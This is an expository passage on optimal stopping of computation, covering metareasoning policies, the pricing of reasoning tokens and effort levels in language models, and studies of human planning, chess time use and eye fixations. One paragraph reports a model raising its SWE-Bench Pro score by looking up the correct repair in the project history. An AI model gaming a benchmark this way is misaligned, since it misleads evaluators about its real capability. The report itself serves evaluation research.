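*Learning to select computations* points out that the myopic rule is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Under that condition, once a step improves the decision too little to be worth taking, so does every later step. The worked example violates the condition, as even the average results show. If the agent always runs a fixed number of simulations, the average value of its choice, before any deduction for computation, is 0.5 with none, then 0.583, 0.583, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.607 with one to five. The second simulation adds nothing, but the third adds 0.017.

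An experimenter might plot a system's average accuracy against its amount of computation and take the best stopping point to be the first one where the gain from another step is less than the penalty for taking it. With a penalty of 0.005, this first-drop rule picks one simulation, which nets 0.578, but three simulations would net 0.585. The rule tends to stop too early when a flat stretch comes before a further gain, and a reasoning model partway through checking its answer could easily produce such a stretch. Random error makes this worse, because a measured curve may dip by chance.

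A better way to use the curve is to subtract the total computation penalty at every length and take the highest point, however far along it is. This gives the best fixed length. At the original penalty of 0.01 per simulation, that length is one simulation, with a net value of 0.5733. The optimal rule gets 0.5768 because it runs extra simulations only when the results are close. An average curve can't show when to do this because it combines runs where the answer is already clear with runs that are still tied, so a stopping point taken from it will be too late for some runs and too early for others.

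### Looking at one option at a time

Hay and colleagues' own approximation, the blinkered policy, can plan any number of computations ahead but assumes that they all concern the same option. For each option, it treats the best other option as having a known payoff and solves the resulting two-option problem exactly. When success rates are uniform between 0 and 1, each of these small problems is the worked example with a different value of $\lambda$. Solving 25 of them is easy, unlike solving the joint problem with 25 uncertain options.

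In the worked example the blinkered policy is exact because only option B is uncertain. With several uncertain options it can undervalue a computation, because it doesn't account for how a result about one option may make another worth examining. In the earlier three-option counterexample, examining option 2 when option 3 is worth 0 has a dynamic VOC of 0.0125, all of it due to the chance to examine option 1 afterwards, but the blinkered estimate is −0.2. Blinkered estimates always lie between the myopic value and the true one, so the blinkered policy, like the myopic rule, can stop too early but not too late.

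Hay and colleagues compared the blinkered policy with others, including the myopic rule, on problems with 25 options and a range of penalties per simulation. They measured the utility lost through a wrong final choice plus the total penalty for the simulations. The blinkered policy lost the least. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty per simulation shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

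The guarantee requires that computations about one option reveal nothing about the others. That holds for separate slot machines, but not for the possible answers to an arithmetic question. Only one answer can be correct, so evidence for 107 degrees is also evidence against 106. The condition also fails in planning when two plans share their first few moves, because one simulation then gives the agent information about both.

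### Static and dynamic values in tree search

In planning, the agent may be able to think again after its first move, which affects what the move is worth. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. A player chooses a room and then picks one box in it. The rooms are equally good if the player has to pick blindly, but the room with five boxes is better if the player can look inside them after entering. For example, if each box is equally likely to hold any amount between 0 and 100 dollars, a blind pick is worth 50 dollars on average in either room, whereas the best of two boxes averages about 67 dollars and the best of five about 83.

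Sezener and Dayan define a move's static value as its value if the agent does no further thinking, and its dynamic value as its value if the agent will later resolve all remaining uncertainty. They prove that for any set of further computations the agent might plan, the move's expected value lies between these two. The static value is too low if the agent will think again, and the dynamic value is too high if the agent won't have time to resolve everything. "Dynamic" has a different meaning in the dynamic VOC, which assumes that the agent makes the best use of later computations and subtracts a penalty for performing them.

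Sezener and Dayan tested programs that choose each simulation by how much it is expected to raise the static or the dynamic value of the best move. On peg solitaire, with nine pegs on a four-by-four board, the static version left the fewest pegs when only a few simulations were allowed. With more simulations, the dynamic version did as well as the best competing method. These experiments measured how well the programs used a fixed number of simulations, so they don't show when a program should stop. The programs also had no penalty for computation and would stop only when no simulation had any value.

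Their criticism of earlier methods does concern stopping. A common formula for the value of a simulation counts only the chance that it changes the agent's first move. The formula gives no value to a simulation that would improve only the second move, so a program that uses it can stop while further simulation would still help. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a model that works on a long task, by checking only whether further thinking would have changed its next action. But neither the static nor the dynamic value corrects the error in the worked example. Option B involves a single choice with no later decisions, so the two values are the same, and both versions behave like the myopic rule there.

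### A learned mixture

All the approximations so far that have a guaranteed direction of error tend to stop early. Rules based on an upper bound on the value of computation tend to stop late instead. For game programs with no prior beliefs about success rates, Hay and colleagues derived such a bound from the observed averages alone and stopped simulating when it fell below a set threshold. In the worked example, if 70 percent of option B's simulations kept succeeding, this bound would fall below 0.01 only after about 26 simulations, whereas the optimal rule would stop after at most five. Still, on a nine-by-nine Go board, a program that used the bound to choose simulations and decide when to stop, and saved unused simulations for later moves, won 64 percent of games against the standard version with 10,000 simulations per move. Some of that advantage came from choosing better simulations,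 not from stopping at better times.

Bayesian metalevel policy search, the method that *Learning to select computations* introduced, combines a low estimate with a high one. The benefit of continuing is at least the myopic value before cost and at most the value of perfect information. The method estimates the VOC of computation $x$ as

$$w_1\,\text{VOI}_1(x) + w_2\,\text{VPI} + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(x) - w_4\,c,$$

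where $\text{VOI}_1$ is the myopic value before cost, VPI is the value of perfect information, and $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only those facts that bear on $x$. The first three weights add up to one. The fourth is at least one, because continuing usually leads to more than one computation. The agent performs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

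The worked example shows why a mixture can succeed where the myopic rule fails. After one success, the myopic value before cost is zero and perfect information is worth 1/24, or about 0.042. Continuing with the optimal rule is actually worth 0.0214 before cost, about halfway between the two, and takes 1.8 more simulations on average. With a weight of 0.51 on perfect information and 1.8 on cost, the formula gives the correct value for that state.

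The right weights differ from state to state, so the method looks for a single set that works well overall. It tries sets of weights, measures the average net reward of each, and uses a statistical model of the results to decide which set to try next. Learning is fast because the method has to find at most three numbers.

One test was purely about when to stop. The agent predicted one of two outcomes, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. It could first collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. This problem is small enough to compute the best stopping rule by backward induction. At penalties from 0.001 to 0.1, the learned rule scored at most 5.19 percent below the optimum. The shortfall was largest at the lowest penalty and was not statistically significant above 0.0025. On average, the learned rule scored 20.3 percent higher than the myopic rule.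 When the experimenters fitted the formula directly to the exact values, the fit relied mainly on the value of perfect information at the lowest penalty and entirely on the myopic value at a penalty of 0.1. This makes sense because planning beyond the next step rarely helps when the penalty is that high.

In a second test, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown success rates. The learned rule averaged 0.6535, or 99.1 percent of the optimal 0.6596. The blinkered policy was slightly better at 0.6559, the myopic rule scored 0.60, and using every available computation scored 0.20. The experimenters also trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning system that starts without any of these formulas. After more than 200,000 practice problems, it reached 0.58, below the myopic rule. So a network trained on exactly the right objective can still perform clearly worse than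 the best rule, even in a problem where that rule is known. Modern training methods are stronger, but the result is a reason to measure a trained policy's quality instead of inferring it from the objective.

In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay got better results in the board game Hex by starting reinforcement learning from UCT, an existing bandit-based rule for choosing simulations. The learning improved on UCT when the program could run only a small number of simulations.

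A third set of tests in *Learning to select computations* shows how quickly comparison with the exact optimum becomes impossible as a problem grows. The agent planned a path through a branching tree in which every position held an unknown reward of 1 or −1. It could reveal rewards one at a time, with a deduction from its score for each. A tree with three levels of branching has 15 positions, each of which may be unknown, good or bad, so there are about 14 million possible states of knowledge. With one more level, there are about 600 trillion. On trees with two or three levels, the learned rule reached 98.4 percent of the optimum. On taller trees, the experimenters could compare it only with other approximations. Across all sizes, it averaged 0.392 per move, compared with 0.368 for a version of the blinkered policy adapted to trees and 0.307 for the myopic rule. These averages don't show how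 far the learned rule fell short of the optimum on the taller trees.

### Choosing a reference

Even when the exact rule can't be computed, two of the quantities above can identify some clear mistakes. Stopping is a mistake if the myopic VOC is positive. Continuing is a mistake if perfect information is worth less than the penalty for one more computation, since no result could make up for that penalty. In the worked example, perfect information is worth 0.042 after one success, 0.016 after two in a row and 0.006 after three. With a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, an agent that simulates again after three straight successes is therefore certainly wrong. After one or two successes neither test is conclusive, but backward induction shows that the agent should continue after one and stop after two.

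Both tests carry over to a reasoning model. If a correct answer earns one point, perfect information is worth at most one minus the model's current chance of being right. A model that is right 99 percent of the time in a certain kind of situation can gain at most 0.01 points there, so if every thousand tokens deducts 0.02 points, thinking for another thousand would lower its expected score. This test doesn't require the model to update its beliefs correctly, because no way of thinking can raise accuracy above 100 percent. The main difficulty is estimating the chance of being right from information available at that point in the trace. Sorting the traces by whether their answers were correct uses information that the model didn't have.

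Between the two limits, an evaluator needs to estimate the best rule. If the options are independent and their possible results are known, the blinkered policy is a good choice because it came within about 0.6 percent of the optimum in the comparison above. If the evaluator can simulate the agent's computations, as in the tree problems, a learned mixture is likely to be better. However, the learned mixture requires an exact model of what each computation might reveal, which nobody has for the next thousand tokens of a reasoning trace.

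For a language model, the practical reference is therefore the best of several stopping rules that use only the trace so far. The evaluator fits the rules on one set of questions and compares their net value with the model's on another, because a rule chosen for its results on one set will have done well there partly by luck. If a rule does better than the model, the difference is a minimum estimate of how far the model falls short of the optimum. If none does, the model may still be far from the optimum, since a better rule might exist that nobody tried. A hindsight oracle, which picks the stopping point after seeing which answers were correct, overstates the shortfall because it penalizes the model for not knowing what it could not have known. Both comparisons also need a penalty for each token, and changing that penalty can change whether the model stopped too early or too late.

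## Setting the price of computation

The best stopping point depends on the price of computation, which is the cost of one more unit of computation, measured in the same units as the value of the decision. An evaluator should fix this price before looking at where the model stopped. Otherwise the test is weak. If a model generates 8,000 tokens when 2,000 would have given nearly the same accuracy, anyone can defend it by assuming that tokens are almost free. Before setting a price, the evaluator has to know which stopping problem the model faces, because some don't have a price.

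### Budget, price and proof

Tuisov separates three problems with different stopping conditions. An agent with a fixed budget of computation wants the best decision it can reach within that budget. Unused computation is worth nothing, so the agent should continue as long as any computation within the remaining budget might improve the decision. An agent with a price on each unit of computation faces the problem discussed so far, and should stop according to the dynamic VOC. An agent that needs a certificate may stop only once it can prove its answer correct, and it wants to find the proof with as little computation as possible. A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, is an example of this third kind, because it continues until it has established that no shorter route exists.

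Suppose a model is 99 percent sure of an answer and could check it using another thousand tokens. If it has a fixed token budget and no other use for the tokens, it should check. If a correct answer earns one point and the score drops by 0.02 points for every thousand tokens, it should answer now, because checking can raise its expected score by at most 0.01 before the deduction. If it has to produce a machine-checkable proof, being 99 percent sure isn't enough and it has to keep working. A model trained under a token limit may therefore overthink when an evaluator deducts points for each token, because nothing in its training discouraged that.

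A fixed budget by itself puts a price on computation when the agent has more than one use for it. Computation used on one question is unavailable for the others, and its opportunity cost is the value it would have produced there. In an invented example, a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly after 1,000 tokens, 72 percent after 2,000, 78 percent after 4,000 and 80 percent after 8,000. It has ten such questions and 40,000 tokens in total.

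The best plan is 4,000 tokens per question, for an average of 7.8 correct answers. Extending one question to 8,000 tokens would add 0.02 correct answers, but freeing the extra 4,000 tokens by cutting two other questions to 2,000 each would lose 0.12. At this budget, the model loses 0.03 correct answers for every thousand tokens it takes away from other questions. If the total were only 20,000 tokens, the best plan would be 2,000 per question, and taking away another thousand would lose 0.12 correct answers. Neither case has a stated price for tokens, but the model does best by acting as if there were one, and that price is higher when the budget is tighter.

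Tuisov points out that ranking computations by value per token and working down the list until the budget runs out requires extra assumptions, for example that the agent can divide its resources freely. Suppose 8,000 tokens remain, and the agent can run either a short check that gains 0.10 points for 5,000 tokens or a long one that gains 0.12 points for 8,000. The short check gains more per token, but the long check is the better choice if the 3,000 tokens left over from the short one have no use. The problem largely disappears if the limit only has to hold on average over many questions, because a fixed price per token can then replace the limit.

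### The implied price

The same invented figures show how the best stopping point changes with the price of computation. A correct answer is again worth one point, and prices are in points per thousand tokens.

| Tokens | Accuracy | Net value at a price of 0.02 | Prices at which this stop is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Above 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.005 to 0.03 |
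| 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.64 | Below 0.005 |

At a price of 0.02 per thousand tokens, the best of these stops is 4,000 tokens, and a model that continues to 8,000 loses 0.06 points. At any price below 0.005, stopping at 8,000 is best. Each boundary in the last column is the gain in accuracy between two neighbouring stops divided by the extra tokens in thousands. For example, accuracy rises by 0.02 from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so the boundary is 0.02 / 4 = 0.005.

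The last column gives the implied price of each stop, which is the price at which stopping there would have been best. The price is a range because there are only four stops to compare. A model that always stops at 8,000 tokens has an implied price of at most half a percentage point of accuracy per thousand tokens. An operator who knows what tokens cost and what correct answers are worth can judge whether that price is acceptable.

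Some stopping points have no implied price. Suppose accuracy at 4,000 tokens were 0.73 instead of 0.78. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would then be worthwhile only at prices below 0.005, while stopping there rather than continuing to 8,000 would be worthwhile only at prices above 0.0175. No price meets both conditions, so always stopping at 4,000 tokens would be a mistake at any price.

When a stop has an implied price, that price cannot justify the stop, because the evaluator calculated it by assuming the stop was the best one. Nor does it show that the model represents a price. Comparing implied prices across questions is a stronger test, because a single price should fit all questions with the same stakes.

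Doubling the value of a correct answer also doubles every implied price in the table. The boundaries are sensitive to random error because they come from small differences in accuracy. If an evaluator measured accuracies of 78 and 80 percent on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −1.6 to 5.6 points. The boundary at 0.005 could then lie anywhere from below zero to about 0.014. Using the same questions at both lengths usually narrows this interval.

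### What thinking costs in 2026

Developers usually access commercial models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Many APIs have an effort setting like the one Anthropic offers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on a mathematics competition, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two sets of tasks in which the model worked as an agent on a computer.

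OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 75.7 percent of the mathematics problems correctly at low effort, 85.3 percent at medium, 94.7 percent at high and 96.7 percent at the top setting tested. Whether the final gain of two percentage points is worth buying depends on the price. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The extra spending was unnecessary, but a buyer doesn't know beforehand which tasks the model will solve at low effort.

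Higher effort can also raise a model's score without improving its thinking. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a model could look up the correct repair in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the top setting, and its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1 percent at both settings. They tested only 44 tasks, so they could have missed a real gain of several points, but the original figures would have made high effort look much more valuable than it was.

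Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much as at low effort on agent tasks it solved at every setting, and it averaged 21.5 calls rather than 5.4. Each call includes the growing record of the task as input, which the buyer also pays for.

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured cost per correct answer. Moon sent each of 30 competition problems to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. A correct answer cost 8.7 cents with effort set to high and 7.7 cents with no setting. The high setting cost about one cent more per call, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. Its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher, but the 95 percent interval ran from −2.7 to 4.7, so the experiment detected no difference in accuracy.

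These figures provide little evidence about the value of extra effort. Anthropic's documentation gives high as this model's default, so both requests nominally asked for the same effort level. Moon also always queued the explicit request first, and either that order or a change in the service could explain the difference in cost.

Cost per correct answer is a poor guide to when to stop, because it averages over all the tokens. In the invented example it is lowest at 1,000 tokens whatever the price, yet stopping there is best only if the price is above 0.12 points per thousand tokens. The decision depends on the cost of an additional correct answer, which on Moon's point estimates is about 77 cents, roughly nine times the average. The interval for the accuracy difference includes zero, so the extra spending may not have improved accuracy at all.

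The bill also leaves out the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. If a model generates 50 tokens per second, a speed chosen here for illustration, a thousand tokens take 20 seconds, or about 19 cents of the user's time. With the accuracy figures in the table and no other costs, the best stopping point would be 4,000 tokens if a correct answer is worth $10, and 8,000 if it is worth $50. Including waiting time raised the average cost of GPT-5.6 Sol at its top setting on the software repairs from $1.24 to $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so the price is lower for someone who works on another task.

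### Who sets the effort level

The buyer sets the effort level before the model starts, or else the provider's default applies. Moon found that defaults differ between models, with medium for the GPT-5.6 models and high for several Claude models. Buyers get little help in choosing a level. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something, such as a repair, whose buyer cannot tell even afterwards how much of it was needed. When the models picked an effort level from the task description, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

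A simple rule worked better. It starts at the lowest effort and tries again at the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. Compared with always using the highest effort, the median saving across models was 25.3 percent on the mathematics problems and 41.5 percent on the science questions. The rule also solved at least as many tasks for every model, which is unsurprising because every task it fails at low effort still gets an attempt at the highest. It requires a reliable outside check, which many users don't have.

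The model normally receives a level such as "low" or "high", without being told what tokens cost, how much the user minds waiting or what a correct answer is worth. The meaning of a level can also depend on how the developer trained the model. According to Sun and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with an adjustable effort value and a cost per token, which resembles a price. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 instead learned from penalties for exceeding a token budget on each problem. If a model stops at the wrong point for its user's actual price, this may be because nobody told it the price. An evaluator can separate this from a faulty halting policy by stating the price and the value of a correct answer in the prompt, although a model may still not know how to use them.

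### The regress objection

Even when the price of computation is known, the regress Horvitz encountered remains an objection to the idea of a best stopping rule, because deciding whether to think also takes thought. *Cognitive Economics*, a blog post on the economics of limited thinking, credits the economist John Conlisk with emphasizing this problem in 1996. It adds that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than making the decision.

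In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) describes an agent that can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has the number in front of it, so in principle it knows which option is better, but in practice it has to calculate. It may not know how long the calculation will take or whether its calculator can handle it. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but first it has to decide whether the book is worth buying. An economist seems to contradict himself if he says that the agent is too limited to pick the best action but that it picks the best way of deciding.

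Mongin (2000) goes further in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, arguing that optimizing can be positively irrational when the agent's own calculations cost too much for what they achieve. His argument uses a model of a firm's decision adapted from *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988), and he admits that the conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. He traces the regress in philosophy to an old argument that Gilbert Ryle revived in 1949. As Lin (2014) notes, people do stop at some finite point in daily life, and the philosophical problem is to explain what makes that rational.

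Lipman replies that the regress is for the economist who builds the model to handle, and the agent doesn't have to think through it. He starts with the available actions, adds every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about them, then every way of resolving the uncertainty about those, and so on. He proves that if this continues past all the finite levels, it eventually reaches a point where nothing remains to add. The agent can then choose the option that seems best, since every way of thinking further is already among the options. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show how long to think. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that such enormous problems have little to do with those that limited agents face, because each level is harder to solve than the last and soon adds little benefit.

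Horvitz's practical answer, to keep the control calculation fast, avoids problems of this size. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a program whose result is worth $1 - e^{-kt}$ after $t$ seconds, where $k$ is the rate of improvement and each second of delay costs $c$. If $c$ is below $k$, the best stopping time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{k}{c}.$$

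With $k = 0.1$, the program should run for 9.16 seconds if $c$ is 0.04, but only 2.23 seconds if $c$ is 0.08. They allow 0.01 seconds for calculating this, which lowers the net value by 0.0008 when $c$ is 0.08. A program that skipped the calculation and ran for 9.16 seconds would have a net value of −0.13 instead of 0.02, which is worse than not running at all. In this model, the calculation always takes the same time and gives the exact answer. Deciding whether to do it could therefore save at most 0.0008, so the agent can ignore the higher levels of metareasoning. A real program would also have to estimate $k$, which the model takes as given.

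Horvitz and Breese also let the program spend time planning, which makes the work that follows faster. Suppose $k$ starts at 0.1 and each second of planning adds 0.05 (invented figures). Without planning, the program would need 23 seconds to reach 90 percent of the full value. With the best division of time, it needs 11.6 seconds, of which 4.8 are planning and 6.8 are work. To reach only 10 percent, it needs about one second of work and should skip planning. The best share of time for metareasoning therefore depends on the task, and is over 40 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

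Horvitz's other answer was to do the calculation in advance. In the earlier choice between a certain payoff and an uncertain option, the designer does the backward induction once, and the agent can then follow the best rule any number of times just by comparing two counts.

Training can produce a stopping policy when nobody can calculate one, and each stopping decision then takes little computation. The regress moves to the designer, who still has to decide how long to train, but an evaluator can compare the trained policies by their net value without resolving it.

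A stopping rule worked out in advance is right only for the price its designer assumed, unless the price is one of its inputs. The rule for the uncertain option assumes a price of 0.01 points per simulation, so it would stop too early if the price were much lower. Likewise, a learned halting policy may be optimal for the price used in training and still stop at the wrong point for a user who faces a different price.

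## How people compare with the best stopping rule

Psychologists have the same problem with people, because nobody can look up the right penalty for a minute of a particular person's thinking. They have still compared human thinking with the best stopping rule, in tasks that range from choosing a snack to playing chess. People often come close to the rule, and their departures from it tend to be systematic. How much these findings mean depends on how the researchers arrived at the penalty.

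### Resource-rational analysis

Most of this work uses resource-rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best use of limited time and computing capacity. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman described the method in 2015, and Lieder and Griffiths gave a fuller account in 2020. It has five steps:

1. State the problem that the person is trying to solve.
2. Specify the mental operations that the person could use and what each one costs.
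3. Work out which strategy, among those that use only these operations, gives the best balance of results and costs.
4. Compare that strategy's predictions with what people do.
5. If the two differ, revise the problem or the assumed limits and start again, or stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

For someone choosing a snack, the problem is to pick the one they will enjoy most. One possible operation is to look at a snack and imagine eating it, and its cost is the time this takes. The third step then resembles the calculations in the earlier sections. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* defines the optimal heuristic as the one with the best trade-off between the expected utility of the decision and the expected cost of reaching it:

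$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \big(\mathbb{E}[U(h)] - \mathbb{E}[C(h)]\big).$$

Here $H$ is the set of strategies the person could carry out, $U(h)$ is the utility of the decision that strategy $h$ leads to, and $C(h)$ is the cost of the thinking. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, applied to a mind instead of a machine. A psychologist has to guess both $H$ and $C$, and may revise those guesses in the fifth step, whereas an engineer knows which programs a machine can run.

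The idea goes back to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's theory from the 1950s that people with limited time and computing capacity have to satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Oh and Gobet describe resource-rational analysis as treating bounded rationality as optimality under constraints, no longer as a departure from optimality. A follower of Simon might explain that a person rents the first acceptable flat. A resource-rational analyst would also ask whether that person's standard for "acceptable" is the best one, given how long each viewing takes.

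Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum proposed a closely related idea in 2015 called computational rationality, which they applied to brains, minds and machines. Horvitz also built the medical program Protos.

Psychologists have applied the approach to several kinds of thinking, including memory. Oh and Gobet describe how the feeling of knowing a name that won't come to mind helps a person decide whether to keep searching for it, so they can give up early on searches that are unlikely to succeed.

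### Planning with visible clicks

Planning is hard to study because most of it can't be observed directly. One small route-planning task has only eight possible sequences of moves, but a person could consider the possible rewards in more than 2.7 billion orders, so researchers can infer little from the chosen route about how the person found it.

A task called Mouselab-MDP gets around this by making people click on whatever they want to consider. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* describes it as a map of circles, each hiding a gain or a loss. Clicking on a circle reveals the amount and stands for thinking about that part of the route. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* reports an early version of these experiments.

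In 2022, psychologists at Princeton and three other institutions published four larger experiments. In the first, 95 participants each guided a cartoon spider through 25 webs. Each route took three moves, every hidden amount was equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10, and participants earned a cent for every two points. Clicking to reveal an amount was free, but participants had to wait three seconds after each click. The task was small enough that the experimenters could compute the optimal policy by working backwards.

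Participants earned an average of 0.92 points less per web than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks. They earned 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random.

The experiment could test whether people clicked on the right circles and stopped at the right moments, given an estimate of how much each person minded waiting three seconds. It couldn't show that they clicked the right number of times, because the experimenters had no independent measure of how much each person minded waiting and estimated it from that person's own clicks. They tried values from 0 to 4 points per click and kept the one that fitted best, so someone who clicked a lot was estimated to mind the wait only a little.

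The optimal policy stops mainly when the best route found so far is well ahead of the second best, and gives less weight to the value of the best route. Participants responded to both, but the lead over the second-best route affected their stopping only about a third as strongly as it affected the optimal policy's (a regression coefficient of 1.68 against 4.64). The value of the best route had nearly the same effect as in the optimal policy (0.82 against 0.99). Careless clicking would probably have weakened both effects, so participants seem to have systematically paid too little attention to the alternatives.

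The experimenters also fitted 48 heuristic models. Each combined one of three search orders with up to four simple rules, such as stopping once a route is good enough or ignoring routes that start badly. They fitted every model to some of a person's webs and scored it on the others. The optimal model gave the best predictions for 45 participants, and heuristics that always examine the most promising route gave the best predictions for 41. Such heuristics are close to optimal in this environment, so the result can't show which account is right.

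A second experiment, with 298 participants, separated the models better by changing where the large amounts could be. It is best to check the first step of every route if the large amounts are all at the start, and to follow one route all the way if they are at the end. Participants changed their search order accordingly. The optimal model predicted their behavior better than any heuristic in both environments, but a heuristic did better when large amounts could be anywhere. Across all four experiments, the optimal model predicted people best in seven of eight environments. The myopic rule was generally poor at both earning points and predicting people.

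People departed most clearly from the optimal policy in the third experiment, where 291 participants could click on any circle at any time. When large amounts could be anywhere, people revealed circles in forward order, from the start of a route towards its end, on 92.4 percent of clicks, compared with 75.5 percent for the optimal policy. This barely reduced their earnings, because a policy restricted to forward order earns nearly as much as the optimal one. When the largest amounts were at the end, people usually clicked there first.

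Throughout, amounts stayed on the screen once revealed, so participants did not have to remember them, and they practiced with immediate feedback. People may plan less well without these aids.

### Time per move in chess

In timed chess, a second used on one move is gone for the rest of the game, so researchers don't have to guess from players' behaviour what they lose by thinking longer. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, used more than 12 million online games to find out whether players think longer when thinking helps more. They point out that most earlier experiments assumed this loss without measuring it.

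The researchers estimated the benefit of thinking with Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. According to the chess blog *Science of Chess*, Stockfish first picks one move after a very shallow search (depth 1) and another after a deep one (depth 15). The deep search then evaluates both moves, and the benefit is the difference between their values. The benefit is zero if the obvious capture is also the best move, but large if that capture loses the queen four moves later.

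Players spent more time on positions where the benefit was larger, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly. A weakness of this measure is that, like a hindsight oracle, it evaluates players using the result of a deep search they haven't done yet. When Russek and colleagues considered only what the player could know at the time of the choice, the relationship between time and benefit became stronger.

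They measured the cost of time by how spending it affects a player's prospects. Many theories use the average reward per minute as this cost, but that doesn't work in chess, where the aim is to checkmate before the clock runs out. A simple model with the measured cost reproduced the general shape of the relationship.

Players who think longer when it helps more are adjusting in the right direction, but they could still be thinking for too long or not long enough. A simple habit, such as slowing down when the position is complicated, might also produce this pattern. Russek and colleagues say that different strategies or heuristics could lead to the same behaviour, and they don't assume that players consciously weigh costs and benefits.

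Howard (2021), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested whether chess players spend the right amount of time on each move. If a player stops thinking at the best moment, the benefit of one more second, a better move, would raise the chance of winning by exactly as much as the lost time would lower it. Howard checked this on about 25 million moves from the website Lichess, in games where each player had between 15 seconds and 15 minutes in total. The sample included only games that someone had later reviewed with the chess engine Stockfish, so it may not be typical.

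Howard estimated how the chance of winning depends on the position and on the time both players have left, which gives the loss from using up a second. To estimate the benefit of thinking for that second, Howard compared moves in similar situations under different time limits. Each extra second of thinking helps less than the one before, so a comparison with a shorter limit overstates the benefit of one more second and a comparison with a longer limit understates it. The true benefit lies between these two estimates. If the loss falls outside that range, the player is stopping at the wrong time.

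Howard found no significant mismatch for the best players under any time limit. Weaker players sped up when they had little time left, but still thought for too long. Lichess warns players who are running low on time with a beep and a change in the clock's colour. After this warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes. That can still be an improvement, because the time saved can be worth more than the accuracy lost. Weaker players reacted to the warning more strongly, as expected if they had been overthinking.

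Howard found no error among the strong players, but this doesn't prove that there is none. Howard also assumes that thinking about one move helps with later moves only through the resulting position. If players also remember parts of their analysis, the method understates the benefit of thinking, so the weaker players' mistake is smaller than it looks.

### Eye movements and snacks

People also have to decide when to stop thinking about small choices. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, reanalyzed two experiments in which participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices among snacks they liked. Each choice was between two snacks in one experiment and among three in the other. An eye tracker recorded participants' gaze 50 times a second.

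In the model, every tenth of a second spent looking at a snack gives the person one noisy estimate of how good it is. The model subtracts a penalty for each estimate and another for moving the eyes to a different snack. The person stops when the expected benefit of looking further no longer exceeds the penalties. Computing the best policy exactly is infeasible with three snacks, so the model uses an approximation found by extending Bayesian metalevel policy search.

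They fitted the two costs and three other numbers to the even-numbered choices, then predicted the odd-numbered ones to guard against fitting noise. They used the same five numbers for both experiments, so they could not explain differences between the experiments by adjusting the numbers. The fitted cost of looking was equivalent to about a tenth of a rating point per second.

The model correctly predicted some of those differences. Looks were longer with two snacks than with three. With three, people looked longer at the first snack if they liked it, but with two, this made little difference. However, the model predicted too much looking before difficult choices among three snacks. With two, it too often predicted that people would choose after looking at only one, whereas they tended to look at both.

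An older competing model, the attentional drift diffusion model, fitted some patterns better and others worse. It assumes that where people look affects what they choose, but not that their developing preferences affect where they look. It also simulates eye movements by sampling from the recorded ones, so part of its good fit is guaranteed.

While searching for the best policy, Callaway and colleagues found that many policies with clearly different behaviour had almost the same net value. They ended up using a set of 80 near-optimal policies. A person can therefore look and stop quite differently from the single best policy and lose very little net value.

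The model also had to assume that people initially expected the snacks to be worse than they were, with an estimate a little over halfway from zero to the true average. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch, 2021) analyzed the same two-snack choices with a different optimal model, which assumed an initial estimate of zero. That model also reproduced people's tendency to choose the snack they had looked at longer. People can therefore be described as optimal by two models that assume different initial beliefs.

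### When one sample is enough

Some people seem to decide after imagining a single possible outcome. Vul and colleagues argue in *One and Done?* (2014) that this can be optimal if imagining more would take time.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Given its evidence, the first answer is correct with probability $p$, and $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know $p$, but it can draw samples, each of which favours the first answer with probability $p$. It chooses the answer that most of its samples favour.

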